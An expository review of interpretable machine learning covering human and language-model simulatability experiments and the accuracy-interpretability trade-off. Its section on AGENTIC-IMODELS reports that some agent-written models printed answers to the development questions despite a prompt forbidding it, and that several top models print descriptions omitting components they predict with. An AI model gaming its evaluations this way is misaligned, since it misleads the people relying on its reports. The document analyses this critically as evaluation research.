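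In *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) study which limits make it manageable to compute explanations. Most of the problems they consider are NP-hard in general, but some have efficient algorithms when the model or the explanation is small in a particular respect. This is closer to the human case, because people also need a model to be small to work through it. The model types still differ, since some explanations are harder to compute for unordered sets of rules than for trees.

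The linear model with 1,000 coefficients most clearly shows the difference between what is hard for a computer and what is hard for a person. A computer can take a fraction of a second to find the smallest input change that reverses the model's decision, but no person could do so in their head. Complexity results are therefore a good guide to which models software can help people question, but not to which models people can follow unaided. Barceló and colleagues say that their measure depends on the questions chosen and on the worst case, and they do not present it as the right definition of interpretability.

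### The highest fidelity and the tightest limit

Murdoch and colleagues attribute very high descriptive accuracy to simulatable models because these models are simple. People can read them in full, whereas the designers of the hospital readmission model displayed only six of its terms to make it readable. A reader of the stroke list can also test any belief about it. For example, someone who thinks that age always raises the predicted risk can try a patient with a cerebrovascular disorder at 50 and at 80, and will get 47.8 per cent both times.

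This fidelity concerns the model and not the disease. The list does not show that preventing transient ischaemic attacks would prevent strokes.

Murdoch and colleagues call simulatability a very strong constraint that designers can generally impose only when there are few inputs and the underlying relationship is simple. Sparsity and compositionality still allow a model to grow, because a designer can widen a network while keeping a small share of its weights, or add another curve to an additive model. Simulability limits the total work a reader must do, including combining the parts, and a reader's capacity does not grow with the difficulty of the task.

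Letham and colleagues tested a model that exceeds that limit. Their search produced thousands of plausible lists, and averaging the predictions of all of them raised the AUC from 0.756 to 0.775, about the same as a random forest, which combines many decision trees. But a reader would have to work through every list to reproduce one prediction, and the researchers describe the averaged model as no longer interpretable. They suggest showing users several of the lists as examples, but what users read would then again differ from the model that makes the prediction.

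With better inputs, a simple model is sometimes enough. Murdoch and colleagues describe a project to detect clouds in satellite images of the Arctic, where cloud and ice look alike. The researchers worked with climate scientists to design three features, and a simple classifier using only those features agreed well with expert labels. A person could not have worked through a model that took the raw pixels as input. But as with a concept bottleneck, the reader can simulate only the final step unless they can also follow how the program computes the features from the image.

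## Tests of whether people and language models can simulate these models

Designers usually assume that a small model is simulable, without checking whether anyone can work through it. Researchers can check by giving people the model and asking them to predict its outputs. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of test. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation, then predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output for that input, then predicts the output for a changed version of it.

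A self-explaining model serves as its own explanation. A forward question about the stroke list might be what risk it predicts for the 66-year-old patient with a transient ischaemic attack. For a counterfactual question, a reader might be told that risk and asked what it would be if the patient also had a cerebrovascular disorder. A reader who has the whole list can answer both questions by working down the clauses. A post hoc explanation of one prediction helps less with the counterfactual question, because it need not apply to any other patient.

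### Trees, weighted sums and small networks

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of 930 who passed a simple addition test and said they had tried. Each person saw a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. The models gave yes-or-no answers from two to five inputs with names such as "a" and "b". The tree appeared as a flow chart. For the other two models, participants worked through every multiplication and addition on a worksheet. They then predicted each model's answer if one input changed slightly, without a worksheet to fill in.

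| Share of participants who were right | Forward question | Counterfactual question | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Expected from guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Logistic regression is a standard example of a self-explaining model, but more than a third of the answers about it were wrong, even though these models had at most five inputs. If everyone who could not work through a model guessed, only about 27 per cent of people worked through the logistic regression, compared with 54 per cent for the tree and 20 per cent for the network. On the forward question, the difference between the logistic regression and the network was small enough to be due to chance, perhaps because the two worksheets looked so similar. On the counterfactual question, people did no better than chance with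 the network. Some people spent more than 30 minutes simulating the network.

Slack and colleagues wanted a measure of difficulty that would apply to any type of model, so they counted the operations a computer performs to make one prediction. At each question in a tree, for example, the program looks up an input, checks whether it has reached a leaf and makes a comparison. A path of five questions takes 17 operations, and a path of ten takes 32. People took longer as the count rose, whichever type of model they were using, but their accuracy clearly fell only for trees. The counts for logistic regressions and networks did not overlap, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a longer calculation from that of the type of model.

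The worksheets tested careful arithmetic more than understanding. Someone could fill one in correctly without noticing which input mattered most, or understand the model well and still misplace a decimal point. The results are therefore best read as evidence about whether people can compute one prediction by hand, which is only one of the abilities that definitions of simulability combine.

### New concepts slow readers more than extra lines

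*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) suggests that how hard an explanation is depends on its "cognitive chunks", the basic units a reader has to handle. A chunk can be a raw input or a concept built from several inputs, such as "neurological disorder" for a group of diseases. The paper proposes that defining such concepts could limit how much a person must process at one time.

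In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested how well people could use decision sets, which are collections of if-then rules. They wrote the rules by hand about imaginary aliens' food preferences and medicines, so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. They recruited 900 people and kept 367, mostly by excluding those who failed the practice questions. Participants had to predict a recommendation, check whether a given recommendation was correct, or say whether changing one fact would change whether it was correct.

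The researchers varied one kind of complexity at a time:

| Change to the rules | Extra time to reach a correct answer |
|---|---|
| One more newly defined concept | About 6 seconds |
| One more rule | About 1 second |
| One more term in the recommendation of each rule | About 2 seconds |
| One more repetition of each condition | 1 to 2 seconds, which could be chance |

The effects of extra rules and terms were statistically reliable in only one of the two settings, while the effect of new concepts was reliable in both. None of these changes reliably affected accuracy, perhaps because the instructions put accuracy before speed, so people took longer over difficult questions instead of getting them wrong. The exclusions had also removed many of the people most likely to make mistakes. The type of question mattered more. People were slower and less accurate on counterfactual questions than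 on predictions.

Participants were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when a combination of conditions was written out in full each time than when the rules gave it a name and referred back to that name. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite, and the result counts against the proposal that defining concepts reduces the reader's effort. In Gauderis and colleagues' framework, a new name shortens the model but adds to the effort of interpreting its parts, and here the added effort outweighed the benefit of a shorter model. However, the participants had to learn each name during the task. A doctor already knows the term "neurological disorder", so a concept bottleneck with familiar concepts may not slow its users.

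### Visible weights help only when there are few

The experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, are the largest of these, with 3,800 participants in four studies. People estimated the prices of apartments in New York with the help of a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. What varied was whether the model used two of the facts or all eight, and whether people could see its coefficients. The clear version with two inputs displayed this formula:

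$$\text{price} = \$350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + \$1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - \$260{,}000$$

The researchers chose ten ordinary apartments for which the two models gave the same prediction after rounding, so any difference between the groups had to come from how the model was presented. In the first two experiments, participants guessed the model's prediction for each apartment before seeing it. People who saw the two-input model's coefficients came closest. Those who saw all eight coefficients of the other model did worst, behind even people who saw no coefficients. Showing the coefficients therefore helped people simulate the two-input model but not the eight-input one.

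These three sets of experiments give designers some guidance on what to limit. The length of the calculation for one prediction predicts how long a reader will take, and for trees it also predicts the reader's errors. The number of leaves in a tree is a less direct measure, because each prediction follows a single path. For linear models, the number of visible weights predicts the reader's errors. Repeated conditions hardly matter. New concepts deserve more attention than a count of rules or parameters would suggest, because they can make a model shorter by that count but slower to read.

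### Predicting a model without catching its mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also tested whether people would notice when the model was badly wrong. They invented an apartment of 726 square feet with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two-input model values it at about $1.5 million because each bathroom adds $350,000. In the first two experiments, people who could see the coefficients corrected this prediction less than people who could not. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the two-input model overvalued by $541,000, people with any version of the model made worse estimates than people with no model.

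Clear models did not help on ordinary apartments either. On average, people would have done better to copy the model's prediction than to adjust it, but those with the clear two-input model stayed no closer to it than those with the hidden eight-input model. In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants estimated every price before they learned that there was a model, and then had a chance to revise. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the model:

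$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ is the person's first estimate, $u_2$ is the revised one and $m$ is the model's prediction. Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.5 million and moves to $1.3 million has a weight of 0.6. By this measure, the clear two-input model and the hidden eight-input model influenced people about equally.

This time, people with clear models were no worse at correcting the model's prediction for the strange apartment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the displayed numbers had distracted people from the apartment in the earlier experiments, and that making their own estimates first had forced them to look at it. The fourth experiment tested this explanation on 800 people, who did not have to guess the model's prediction or give an estimate first. People with the clear model again corrected less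 than people with the hidden model. The difference was no longer statistically significant when people saw a red message about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

The researchers attribute the effect to information overload. That fits the poor results with eight coefficients, but the fourth experiment used only the two-input model, whose formula contains three numbers. Seeing how the price added up may instead have made it look justified. A warning would counteract either problem, so the experiments do not show which was responsible.

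A person can simulate a model without seeing where it fails. Someone who multiplies three bathrooms by $350,000 has simulated the model correctly and reproduced its mistake. To catch the mistake, they must compare the prediction with what they know about apartments, and nothing in the formula prompts them to.

Visible coefficients did help the researchers themselves, who designed the strange apartments after reading the formula and noticing that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. Caruana and colleagues similarly found the asthma error by inspecting one graph before anyone relied on the model. This suggests that a readable structure is more useful for reviewing a model in advance than for checking its predictions one by one. The evidence on checking individual predictions comes from members of the public using one linear model, and doctors with a rule list might do better. Poursabzi-Sangdeh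 and colleagues suggest asking users for their own estimate first, warning them about unusual cases, and hiding the coefficients until they ask for them.

### Designing models for a language model to read

Experiments with hundreds of people are slow and expensive, so some researchers now use language models as the readers. Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, go further and design models for such readers. Their reasoning is that AI agents now do much of the work of analysing data, using tools whose graphs and tables suit people. They had a coding agent, either Claude Code or Codex, write new types of model in a repeating cycle:

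1. The agent edits a Python program that fits a model to a table of data, makes predictions and prints a description of the fitted model.
2. An evaluation program fits the model to 65 datasets and ranks its errors against those of other models.
3. GPT-4o reads only the printed description and answers questions about the model's behaviour.
4. The agent sees both results and tries another idea.

The researchers wrote 200 questions, each with its own synthetic data. Some ask for the output at a given input, which is forward simulation, and others ask how the output would change or which input would produce a given output. The researchers let the agent use 43 questions during its search and kept the other 157 for a final test. One model, fitted to data from $y = 3x_0 + 2x_1$ plus noise, printed the equation $2.98x_0 + 1.97x_1 + 0.03x_2 + 0.01$. GPT-4o answered three of the four questions shown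 for this model correctly, but could not find the input that would produce a given output, although this takes only a subtraction and a division.

Nine runs produced 467 working models, which the researchers compared with 16 existing ones by predictive rank, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). TabPFN, a neural network for tabular data, had the best rank among the existing models, at 0.16, but GPT-4o could answer only 17 per cent of the final questions from its description. Ordinary linear regression had the most readable description of the 16, with GPT-4o answering 69 per cent of the questions, but it predicted far less well. A new model called HingeEBM had a rank of 0.19, and GPT-4o could answer 71 per cent of the questions from its description.

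The new models also helped agents analyse data. Singh and colleagues gave four agents 13 research questions for which experts had written model answers, and GPT-4o graded the results out of 10. With a package of ten new models, the average score rose from 4.36 to 7.52 for the weakest agent and from 8.09 to 8.73 for the strongest. Directing the agents to two existing packages of interpretable models made little difference.

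### Equations that leave out part of the model

Some of the new models scored well without being readable. A few printed the answers to the 43 development questions in their descriptions, although the prompt had forbidden it, and then did much worse on the 157 held-out questions. Testing on them revealed this but did not rule out a subtler problem, which affects HingeEBM itself.

HingeEBM first fits a sum of bent lines. If enough variation remains unexplained, it then fits an explainable boosting machine to the errors and adds its output to the prediction. The description omits the boosting machine and reduces each bent line to a single slope. Singh and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to data in which the effect of $x_2$ has a slope of 1.5 above zero but only 0.3 below it. The description, under the heading "Ridge Regression", was

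$$y = 1.97x_0 + 0.52x_1 + 1.54x_2 - 0.12$$

At $x_2 = -2$, the last input contributes about −3.1 to this equation, compared with −0.6 in the process that generated the data. The hidden part of the model compensates for such errors, so the model's predictions are more accurate than the equation's. But a reader who uses the equation to simulate the model will be wrong in this region and have no way of knowing it.

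The printed equation is therefore a post hoc explanation, even though the model produces it. Rudin's objection to such explanations applies in full. It also applies to several of the other highlighted models:

| Model | Predictive rank | Final questions passed | What it prints | What else it uses to predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HingeEBM | 0.19 | 71% | Linear equation | Explainable boosting machine |
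| HybridGAM | 0.29 | 68% | Coefficients and short tables | Random forest |
| TeacherStudentRuleSpline | 0.36 | 80% | Short equation | Boosted trees, for batches of cases |
| TinyDTDepth2 | 0.59 | 71% | Tree with four leaves | Nothing |

Of the ten models that Singh and colleagues highlight, at least four of the five with the best predictive ranks make their predictions using a component that is missing from their printed description. The other five have ranks between 0.48 and 0.62. Much of the apparent success in avoiding the trade-off between prediction and readability therefore comes from predicting with one model and printing a description of another. The questions did not reveal this, probably because they used simple synthetic data and allowed some numerical error, so an approximate equation was often enough to answer them.

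### Would a person find them readable?

Singh and colleagues did not test their models on people and say it is unclear how well their score measures readability for humans. The score probably reflects human readability to some extent, because the agent often kept descriptions short by capping tree depth or the number of inputs, as human designers do, and TinyDTDepth2 would be easy for anyone to follow.

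But different tasks are difficult for people and for language models. Explainable boosting machines are popular partly because a person can understand a curve at a glance. Printed as text, the same curve becomes a long table of steps, and GPT-4o answered only 49 per cent of the questions about it. The score therefore underrates models designed to be viewed as graphs. It may also overrate models that require a lot of arithmetic, since many of the people in the experiments by Slack and colleagues could not complete a weighted sum of five inputs even with a worksheet.

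Language models largely agreed about which descriptions were readable. Scores from GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 correlated with those from GPT-4o at 0.83 and 0.85, although GPT-5.4 was stricter because it more often declined to answer when the description lacked the necessary information. This agreement does not show that people would agree with the models.

The best direct comparison of people and language models is *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), which tested written explanations. In it, 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, with and without the reasons GPT-4 had written for its answer to a related question. The reasons raised people's accuracy from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. On the same task, strong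 language models gained about 15 percentage points and weak ones about 30, averaged over explanations from three models. On the questions people had answered, a language model made the same prediction as the person only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. The study shows that explanations can help language models a lot while barely helping people, but it tested written reasons rather than a model's structure, so it doesn't settle how well people would read the models from Singh and colleagues.

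### Simulators that solve the task themselves

A language model can also predict another model's output without using the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, studied this problem with classifiers that sort short texts, for example by assigning a profession to a biography. Four language models with up to 15 billion parameters had to predict the classifiers' outputs and were given one of three kinds of explanation: concepts found in the classifier's activations, words that had influenced it, or written reasons. All three are post hoc explanations or written rationales, so the study did not test any self-explaining model.

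Half of the test cases were ones that the classifier got wrong, so a simulator that always gave the correct answer would score 50 per cent. On several datasets, the simulators scored more than 70 per cent when they knew only the task and the class names, with no explanations or examples. To do this, they must have matched at least 40 per cent of the classifier's errors. Presumably many of the texts behind these errors were ambiguous in ways that would mislead any reader.

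Adding explanations raised the scores only slightly for three of the four simulators and did not help the fourth. The content of the explanation often made little difference. In one comparison between dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described "dentist" by words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another described it as the opposite of "scholarship" and "professor", and the average score was 71.2 per cent with both. Telling the simulator to copy the classifier even when its own answer would differ generally lowered the scores. Explanations helped most on a set of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulator could rely less on its own judgement.

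Poché and colleagues conclude that the simulators mainly solved the classification task themselves, but note that this does not prove the explanations went unused. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found a related effect in questions about passages of text. Step-by-step reasoning from a Llama model improved predictions of that model's answers by 24.0 percentage points and predictions of other models' answers by 18.2 points on average, so about three-quarters of the gain was not specific to Llama.

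Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0" prevents the simulator from answering from general knowledge, but Poché and colleagues showed that it creates another shortcut. They invented an explanation that consists only of the hidden class name, such as the concept "surgeon" for "Class_0". It contains no information about how the classifier decides, but it scored higher than every real method because it revealed what the labels meant. Removing the names from explanations would not solve the problem, since a word like "scalpel" also reveals the class.

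They recommend that researchers:

- include many cases that the classifier gets wrong;
- compare every method with an explanation that only leaks the class names;
- use several strong simulators and report their results separately;
- repeat the test often enough to give stable estimates, and report the size of each effect;
- choose new or difficult tasks that a simulator cannot solve from general knowledge.

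### What carries over to models read directly

The small gains that Poché and colleagues measured are weak evidence about self-explaining models. A few concepts or highlighted words leave most of a classifier's behaviour undescribed, so a simulator has to infer the rest, whereas a complete rule list describes all of a model's behaviour. The tests by Singh and colleagues also use synthetic data, which prevents the simplest shortcut, using general knowledge to guess how an unnamed $x_0$ affects $y$.

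The shortcut is available again when the inputs have meaningful names. A language model that reads the stroke list could use its medical knowledge, rather than the list, to predict a high risk after a transient ischaemic attack. Similarly, people in the apartment experiments who could not see the coefficients seem to have assumed that the model would account for the unusual number of bathrooms, and they guessed too low a prediction. Any test with real data should therefore include a group that receives the inputs but not the model.

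The leaked class names and the descriptions that contained answers to test questions both help a simulator succeed without describing how the model works. Held-out questions detect copied answers, but not an equation that omits part of the model. To detect such an omission without a reader, researchers can run the printed equation as a program on ordinary data and compare its outputs with the model's predictions.

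The advice to include a classifier's errors applies most directly, because a reader who relies on general knowledge will mispredict the model where it departs from that knowledge. The stroke list assigns a surprisingly low risk to a 55-year-old patient with hemiplegia. This case would make a good test question, because only someone who has followed the clauses is likely to predict the result.

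## What the constraints cost in predictive performance

The stroke list gives a 55-year-old with hemiplegia a surprisingly low risk partly because none of its seven clauses was made for such patients. A larger model could include a separate estimate for them. Letham and colleagues got slightly better predictions by averaging thousands of lists, but nobody could read the result. Many researchers expect every constraint to reduce predictive performance in this way. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, reproduce a figure from DARPA, the American military research agency, that suggests an inherent trade-off between explainability and performance. They also cite a growing body of work that found no such trade-off, and show how both findings can be right.

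### Two sources of error

Their analysis covers yes-or-no predictions. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be all the models that a training program can choose from, and let $\mathcal{H}_I$ be the ones that someone has judged interpretable. The program picks the model $\hat{h}$ that makes the fewest errors on the training data. Its error rate on new cases, $R(\hat{h})$, has two parts:

$$R(\hat{h}) = \underbrace{\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R(h)}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{R(\hat{h}) - \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R(h)}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

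The approximation error is the error rate of the best model in the class, which would remain even with unlimited data. The estimation error is the extra error from choosing a model on a limited sample. It is large when the program overfits by picking a model that matches accidents of the sample.

A constraint cannot lower the approximation error, because the best interpretable model was already available in the full class. It often lowers the estimation error, because a smaller class contains fewer models that fit the sample by luck. If $\hat{h}_I$ is the model chosen under the constraint, the net cost is

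$$R(\hat{h}_I) - R(\hat{h}) = \text{rise in approximation error} - \text{fall in estimation error}$$

When this is negative, the interpretable model predicts better.

How much a constraint can reduce estimation error depends on the amount of data. Dziugaite and colleagues measure the capacity of a class by its VC dimension, the largest number of cases for which the class can match every possible set of yes-or-no answers. With capacity $d$ and $m$ training cases, the gap between training and test error is at most of the order of $\sqrt{d/m}$. If $m$ is far larger than the capacity of the full class, there is almost no estimation error to reduce, so the constraint raises the total error by whatever it adds to the approximation error, which may be nothing. With a moderate amount of data, the constraint can reduce estimation error by more than it adds to approximation error.

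These limits describe the worst case, and a particular flexible method may overfit much less than they allow. The gap can also shrink faster, in proportion to $d/m$, if the class contains a nearly perfect model. Ignoring constants, such a class with a capacity of 100 and 10,000 training cases has a gap of at most 0.01. A restricted class with a quarter of that capacity but no nearly perfect model has a weaker guarantee, with a limit of $\sqrt{25/10{,}000} = 0.05$.

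### Two targets and three constraints

Suppose that each case has 20 inputs, and each input is a fair random bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1. In one problem, the outcome is 1 if at least four of the first seven bits are 1, so it is the majority of those seven. In another, it is the exclusive-or of the first two bits, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The table shows the best accuracy that three kinds of readable model can reach with unlimited data:

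| Constraint | Majority of seven bits | Exclusive-or of two bits |
|---|---|---|
| Use at most three bits | 75% | 100% |
| Add up single-bit terms, fitted to predict the probability | 100% | 50% |
| Use a tree with at most four leaves | 70% | 100% |

A score that gives one point for each of the seven bits that equals 1, and predicts 1 at four points or more, always computes the majority correctly. If a rule can use only three bits, the best one is a majority vote among any three. This vote is right 15 times in 16 when the three bits agree and 11 times in 16 when they split two to one. The three bits agree a quarter of the time, so the vote is right in 75 per cent of cases overall.

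A tree can also compute the majority exactly, but it needs 70 leaves. The path to a leaf that predicts 1 must check four bits that are 1. There are 35 ways for exactly four of the seven bits to be 1, and each needs its own leaf. The same reasoning gives 35 leaves that predict 0.

A decision tree can represent the exclusive-or with four leaves, one for each combination of the two bits. Neither bit alone helps predict the outcome, so the terms of an additive model without pair terms are all flat, and it predicts a probability of one half for every case. A score designed only to reduce misclassification can do somewhat better. Giving one point for each bit that is 1, with a cut-off of one point, classifies three of the four combinations correctly, but no choice of points works for all four. Adding a single pair term makes the additive model exact.

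How much a constraint reduces predictive performance depends on whether it suits the target function. An additive model cannot represent exclusive-or, but a four-leaf decision tree can, so a designer who tried only additive models might wrongly blame interpretability for the failure.

Whether a constraint raises or lowers accuracy can depend on the amount of data. A lookup table that memorises the outcome for every combination of 20 bits in its training data, and guesses the rest, has zero approximation error for any target without noise. But 1,000 training cases cover only about one in a thousand of the 1,048,576 combinations, so the table is right about half the time. On the majority problem, a rule limited to three bits will by then be close to its ceiling of 75 per cent. The table matches that accuracy only after about 727,000 cases and becomes nearly perfect after several million. Limiting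 the rule to three bits therefore raises accuracy by about 25 percentage points on the small dataset and lowers it by about 25 on the very large one. Practical methods such as boosted trees (many small trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before) overtake the three-bit rule with much less data, because they assume that similar cases have similar outcomes.

A constraint that suits the target reduces the data needed without lowering accuracy. There are 77,520 ways to choose seven bits out of 20 for the score. A wrong choice with an error rate above 5 per cent has a chance of at most $0.95^{320}$ of fitting 320 cases perfectly. Even with 77,520 candidates, the chance that at least one such choice fits them all is below 1 per cent, so 320 cases are very likely to be enough for 95 per cent accuracy.

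### A readable form can be hard to find

The training program may fail to find an accurate readable model even when one exists. In the exclusive-or problem, the outcome depends on only two of the 20 bits, and no single bit predicts it. Chance variation in the sample therefore determines which bit a greedily grown tree splits on first, and 18 of the 20 are irrelevant.

Dziugaite and colleagues describe a case in which the constraint raises the computing cost although the readable and unreadable models make the same predictions. Take a rule that approves a loan if the applicant fully meets at least one of three lists of conditions. Finding a rule of this form that fits the data is intractable in general, unless two complexity classes that most researchers consider different are the same. But one can rewrite any such rule as a single long list of requirements, each of which offers alternatives.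 With two short lists, "employed and insured, or wealthy and guaranteed" becomes four requirements:

- employed or wealthy
- employed or guaranteed
- insured or wealthy
- insured or guaranteed

With three lists, each requirement offers three alternatives. A program can find the long form quickly by listing every possible requirement and keeping those that every approved applicant meets. With 20 yes-or-no facts, there are 64,000 possible requirements, since each alternative can be a fact or its opposite. The result may be far too long to read. The long form also needs more data, because the number of cases required for a guarantee grows with the cube of the number of facts, whereas for the short form it grows in proportion to the number of facts. Requiring the short form therefore saves data but makes the search much harder. Weight-sparse transformers are easier to read but also require extra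 computation.

### Do accurate simple models usually exist?

According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability arises when the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one. Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Rudin rejects the idea of a general trade-off and gives examples of interpretable models that perform as well as the best available models, including some cases where choosing an interpretable model improved performance. These examples show that a trade-off is not inevitable, but not how common it is.

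Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, offer a more general argument. It rests on the size of the Rashomon set, which they define by a margin $\theta$ on the training error:

$$\hat{R}_{\text{set}}(\mathcal{F}, \theta) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta \}$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of models, $\hat{L}$ is the error on the training data and $\hat{f}$ is the model with the smallest error. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class in this set. If the set is large, they argue, it probably includes models with other useful properties, such as simplicity. And a simple model that fits the training data well should also do well on new cases, because a simple class leaves less room for overfitting.

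This matters in practice only if large Rashomon sets are common. Semenova and colleagues examined 38 tabular datasets, most with 15 to 25 inputs, and set the margin at 5 percentage points. They estimated each dataset's Rashomon ratio by sampling decision trees of depth seven. They also trained five kinds of model (logistic regression, single trees, support vector machines, random forests and boosted trees). On the datasets with the largest ratios, all five had training errors within about 5 points of one another, and their errors on new data were within about 5 points of their training errors. Logistic regression and single trees therefore performed nearly as well as much larger models. But 5 points is a generous margin for calling models equally accurate, and a difference of that size could matter a great deal in medicine.

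The argument also depends on the Rashomon set containing simple models. Semenova and colleagues prove that it probably does if the simple class is a large enough random sample of the complex one. If 1 per cent of the complex class is accurate, 500 random draws have a 99.3 per cent chance of including an accurate model. They acknowledge that nobody chooses a simple class at random, and the shares of accurate models they measured are far below 1 per cent. Even those they count as large are around $10^{-37}$ or $10^{-38}$ per cent. These figures are less damaging than they look, because a tree of depth seven can have 128 leaves, and nearly all of the $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ ways to label those leaves "yes" or "no" are absurd. Still, random draws would almost never find an accurate model at such ratios, so the argument depends on simple classes being more likely than random samples to include one.

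Another of their theorems specifies what "well placed" means. Every model in the Rashomon set must have a simple model close to it, and a small change in a model must cause only a small change in its error. An accurate complex model then has a simple neighbour that is nearly as accurate. This result depends mainly on the first condition, which assumes that simple models can approximate all the accurate ones. Rules limited to three bits do not satisfy that condition on the majority problem, where there are 35 equally good three-bit votes but none comes within 5 points of the exact model.

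Noise makes simple models more competitive. Suppose that recording errors flip the outcome in 40 per cent of the majority cases. The exact model is then right only 60 per cent of the time and the three-bit vote 55 per cent, so the gap shrinks from 25 points to 5. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, argue that noisier data also lead to larger Rashomon ratios through the way practitioners train their models. They offer this as a reason why simple models so often match black boxes in areas such as criminal justice, health care and lending. The benefit is greater for prediction than for understanding, because the three-bit vote still ignores four of the seven inputs that determine the true outcome, and a scientist would want to know about those.

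The guarantee about new cases assumes that a simple model is nearly the best for the whole population, which can't be checked because nobody can observe the whole population. Semenova and colleagues therefore describe their experiments as evidence for their theory but not proof of it. They recommend an indirect test, which Rudin, Chen and colleagues repeat as a rule of thumb. Before starting a long search for a simpler model, a designer can run several very different algorithms, and if they perform about equally well, the search is probably worthwhile. If they perform differently, a simple and accurate model may still exist. On the exclusive-or problem, for example, logistic regression would do no better than chance and a good flexible method could be perfect, yet a decision tree with only four leaves is exact.

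Rudin, Chen and colleagues extend the argument to image recognition. They cite neural networks that were as accurate as unconstrained ones despite being designed to reason by comparison with known cases or to keep concepts separate. The constraint on these networks is looser than the one on a short score, because a reader cannot work through the layers that process the image.

### Putting a price on a constraint

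Even a designer who accepts that the cost varies needs to know what it is for the data at hand. Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, propose to find the most accurate model at each level of interpretability:

$$\min_{m} \; c(m) \quad \text{subject to } \mathcal{L}(m) \le \ell$$

Here $c(m)$ is the error of model $m$, $\mathcal{L}(m)$ measures how hard it is to interpret, and $\ell$ is the limit on $\mathcal{L}(m)$. Solving the problem for different values of $\ell$ gives a curve of error against the limit, and the rise in error as the limit tightens is the price of interpretability. If $\mathcal{L}$ counts non-zero coefficients, this is best-subset selection for a range of subset sizes.

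Bertsimas and colleagues prefer a measure that reflects how people read. They assume that a reader takes in a linear model one coefficient at a time and a tree one split at a time, so each partial model along the way should make sense. If $m_1, \dots, m_K$ are the partial models, ending with the complete one, they score the sequence by

$$\mathcal{L}_\gamma = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \gamma^k c(m_k)$$

and give each model the score of its best sequence. When $\gamma$ is large, extra steps are heavily penalised and the measure favours short models. When it is small, the early steps dominate, and the measure favours models that are accurate from the first step.

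One example predicts a child's age from height and weight, which are strongly correlated and measured on a common scale. The table shows two ways of adding the coefficients. The first gives the most accurate final model, and the second gives the most accurate model after one step.

| Step | Best final model | Squared error | Best first step | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start with neither | – | 2.04 | – | 2.04 |
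| Add height | 2.12 | 1.13 | 1.27 | 0.42 |
| Add weight | −0.94 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.39 |

Leaving weight out altogether, so that the model uses only one input, raises the error by 0.17, from 0.25 to 0.42. Keeping both inputs but requiring the first step to be as accurate as possible raises it by 0.14, to 0.39. This second model has the same number of coefficients as the model with an error of 0.25, so a measure of sparsity alone would not reflect the difference between them.

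The framework provides a way to measure the trade-off, but it does not show that the trade-off exists on new data. In these examples, $c(m)$ is the error on the data used to fit the model. Relaxing the limit can never raise that error, so the curve slopes the same way even when the extra terms only fit noise, and it will tend to overstate the loss in accuracy. Plotting the error on held-out cases instead would account for any reduction in estimation error from the constraint. The measured loss also depends on the chosen measure of interpretability, and the assumption that people read models in small steps needs testing on people.

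### Comparisons on real data

The largest recent comparison is *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, which covers 16 interpretable methods and 216 real datasets. On the 137 datasets with a numerical outcome, performance depended heavily on the form of the model. Explainable boosting machines ranked first. The next three methods can also represent curved relationships: symbolic regression (which searches for a short formula), IGANN (a neural additive model) and a lasso given squares and products of the inputs. Linear models, small trees and predictions based on the most similar known cases did worst.

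On the 79 datasets with a yes-or-no outcome, explainable boosting machines kept a slight lead. Naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, did badly, but the others performed similarly. One likely reason is that a yes-or-no prediction only has to put each case on the right side of a boundary, which models of quite different forms can often do.

Sparsity itself had little effect on accuracy. The lasso used fewer coefficients than ordinary linear regression, with no statistically significant difference in accuracy. Optimal sparse trees were much smaller than greedy ones and only slightly less accurate, but they took about 100 times as long to train. The paper calls this an "interpretability tax". IGANN took the longest of the methods whose training times the paper compares, although the tests ran on a single processor core and a graphics processor would have helped. Part of the extra training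 time is due to flexibility, because boosting machines and neural additive models also take longer to train than linear models.

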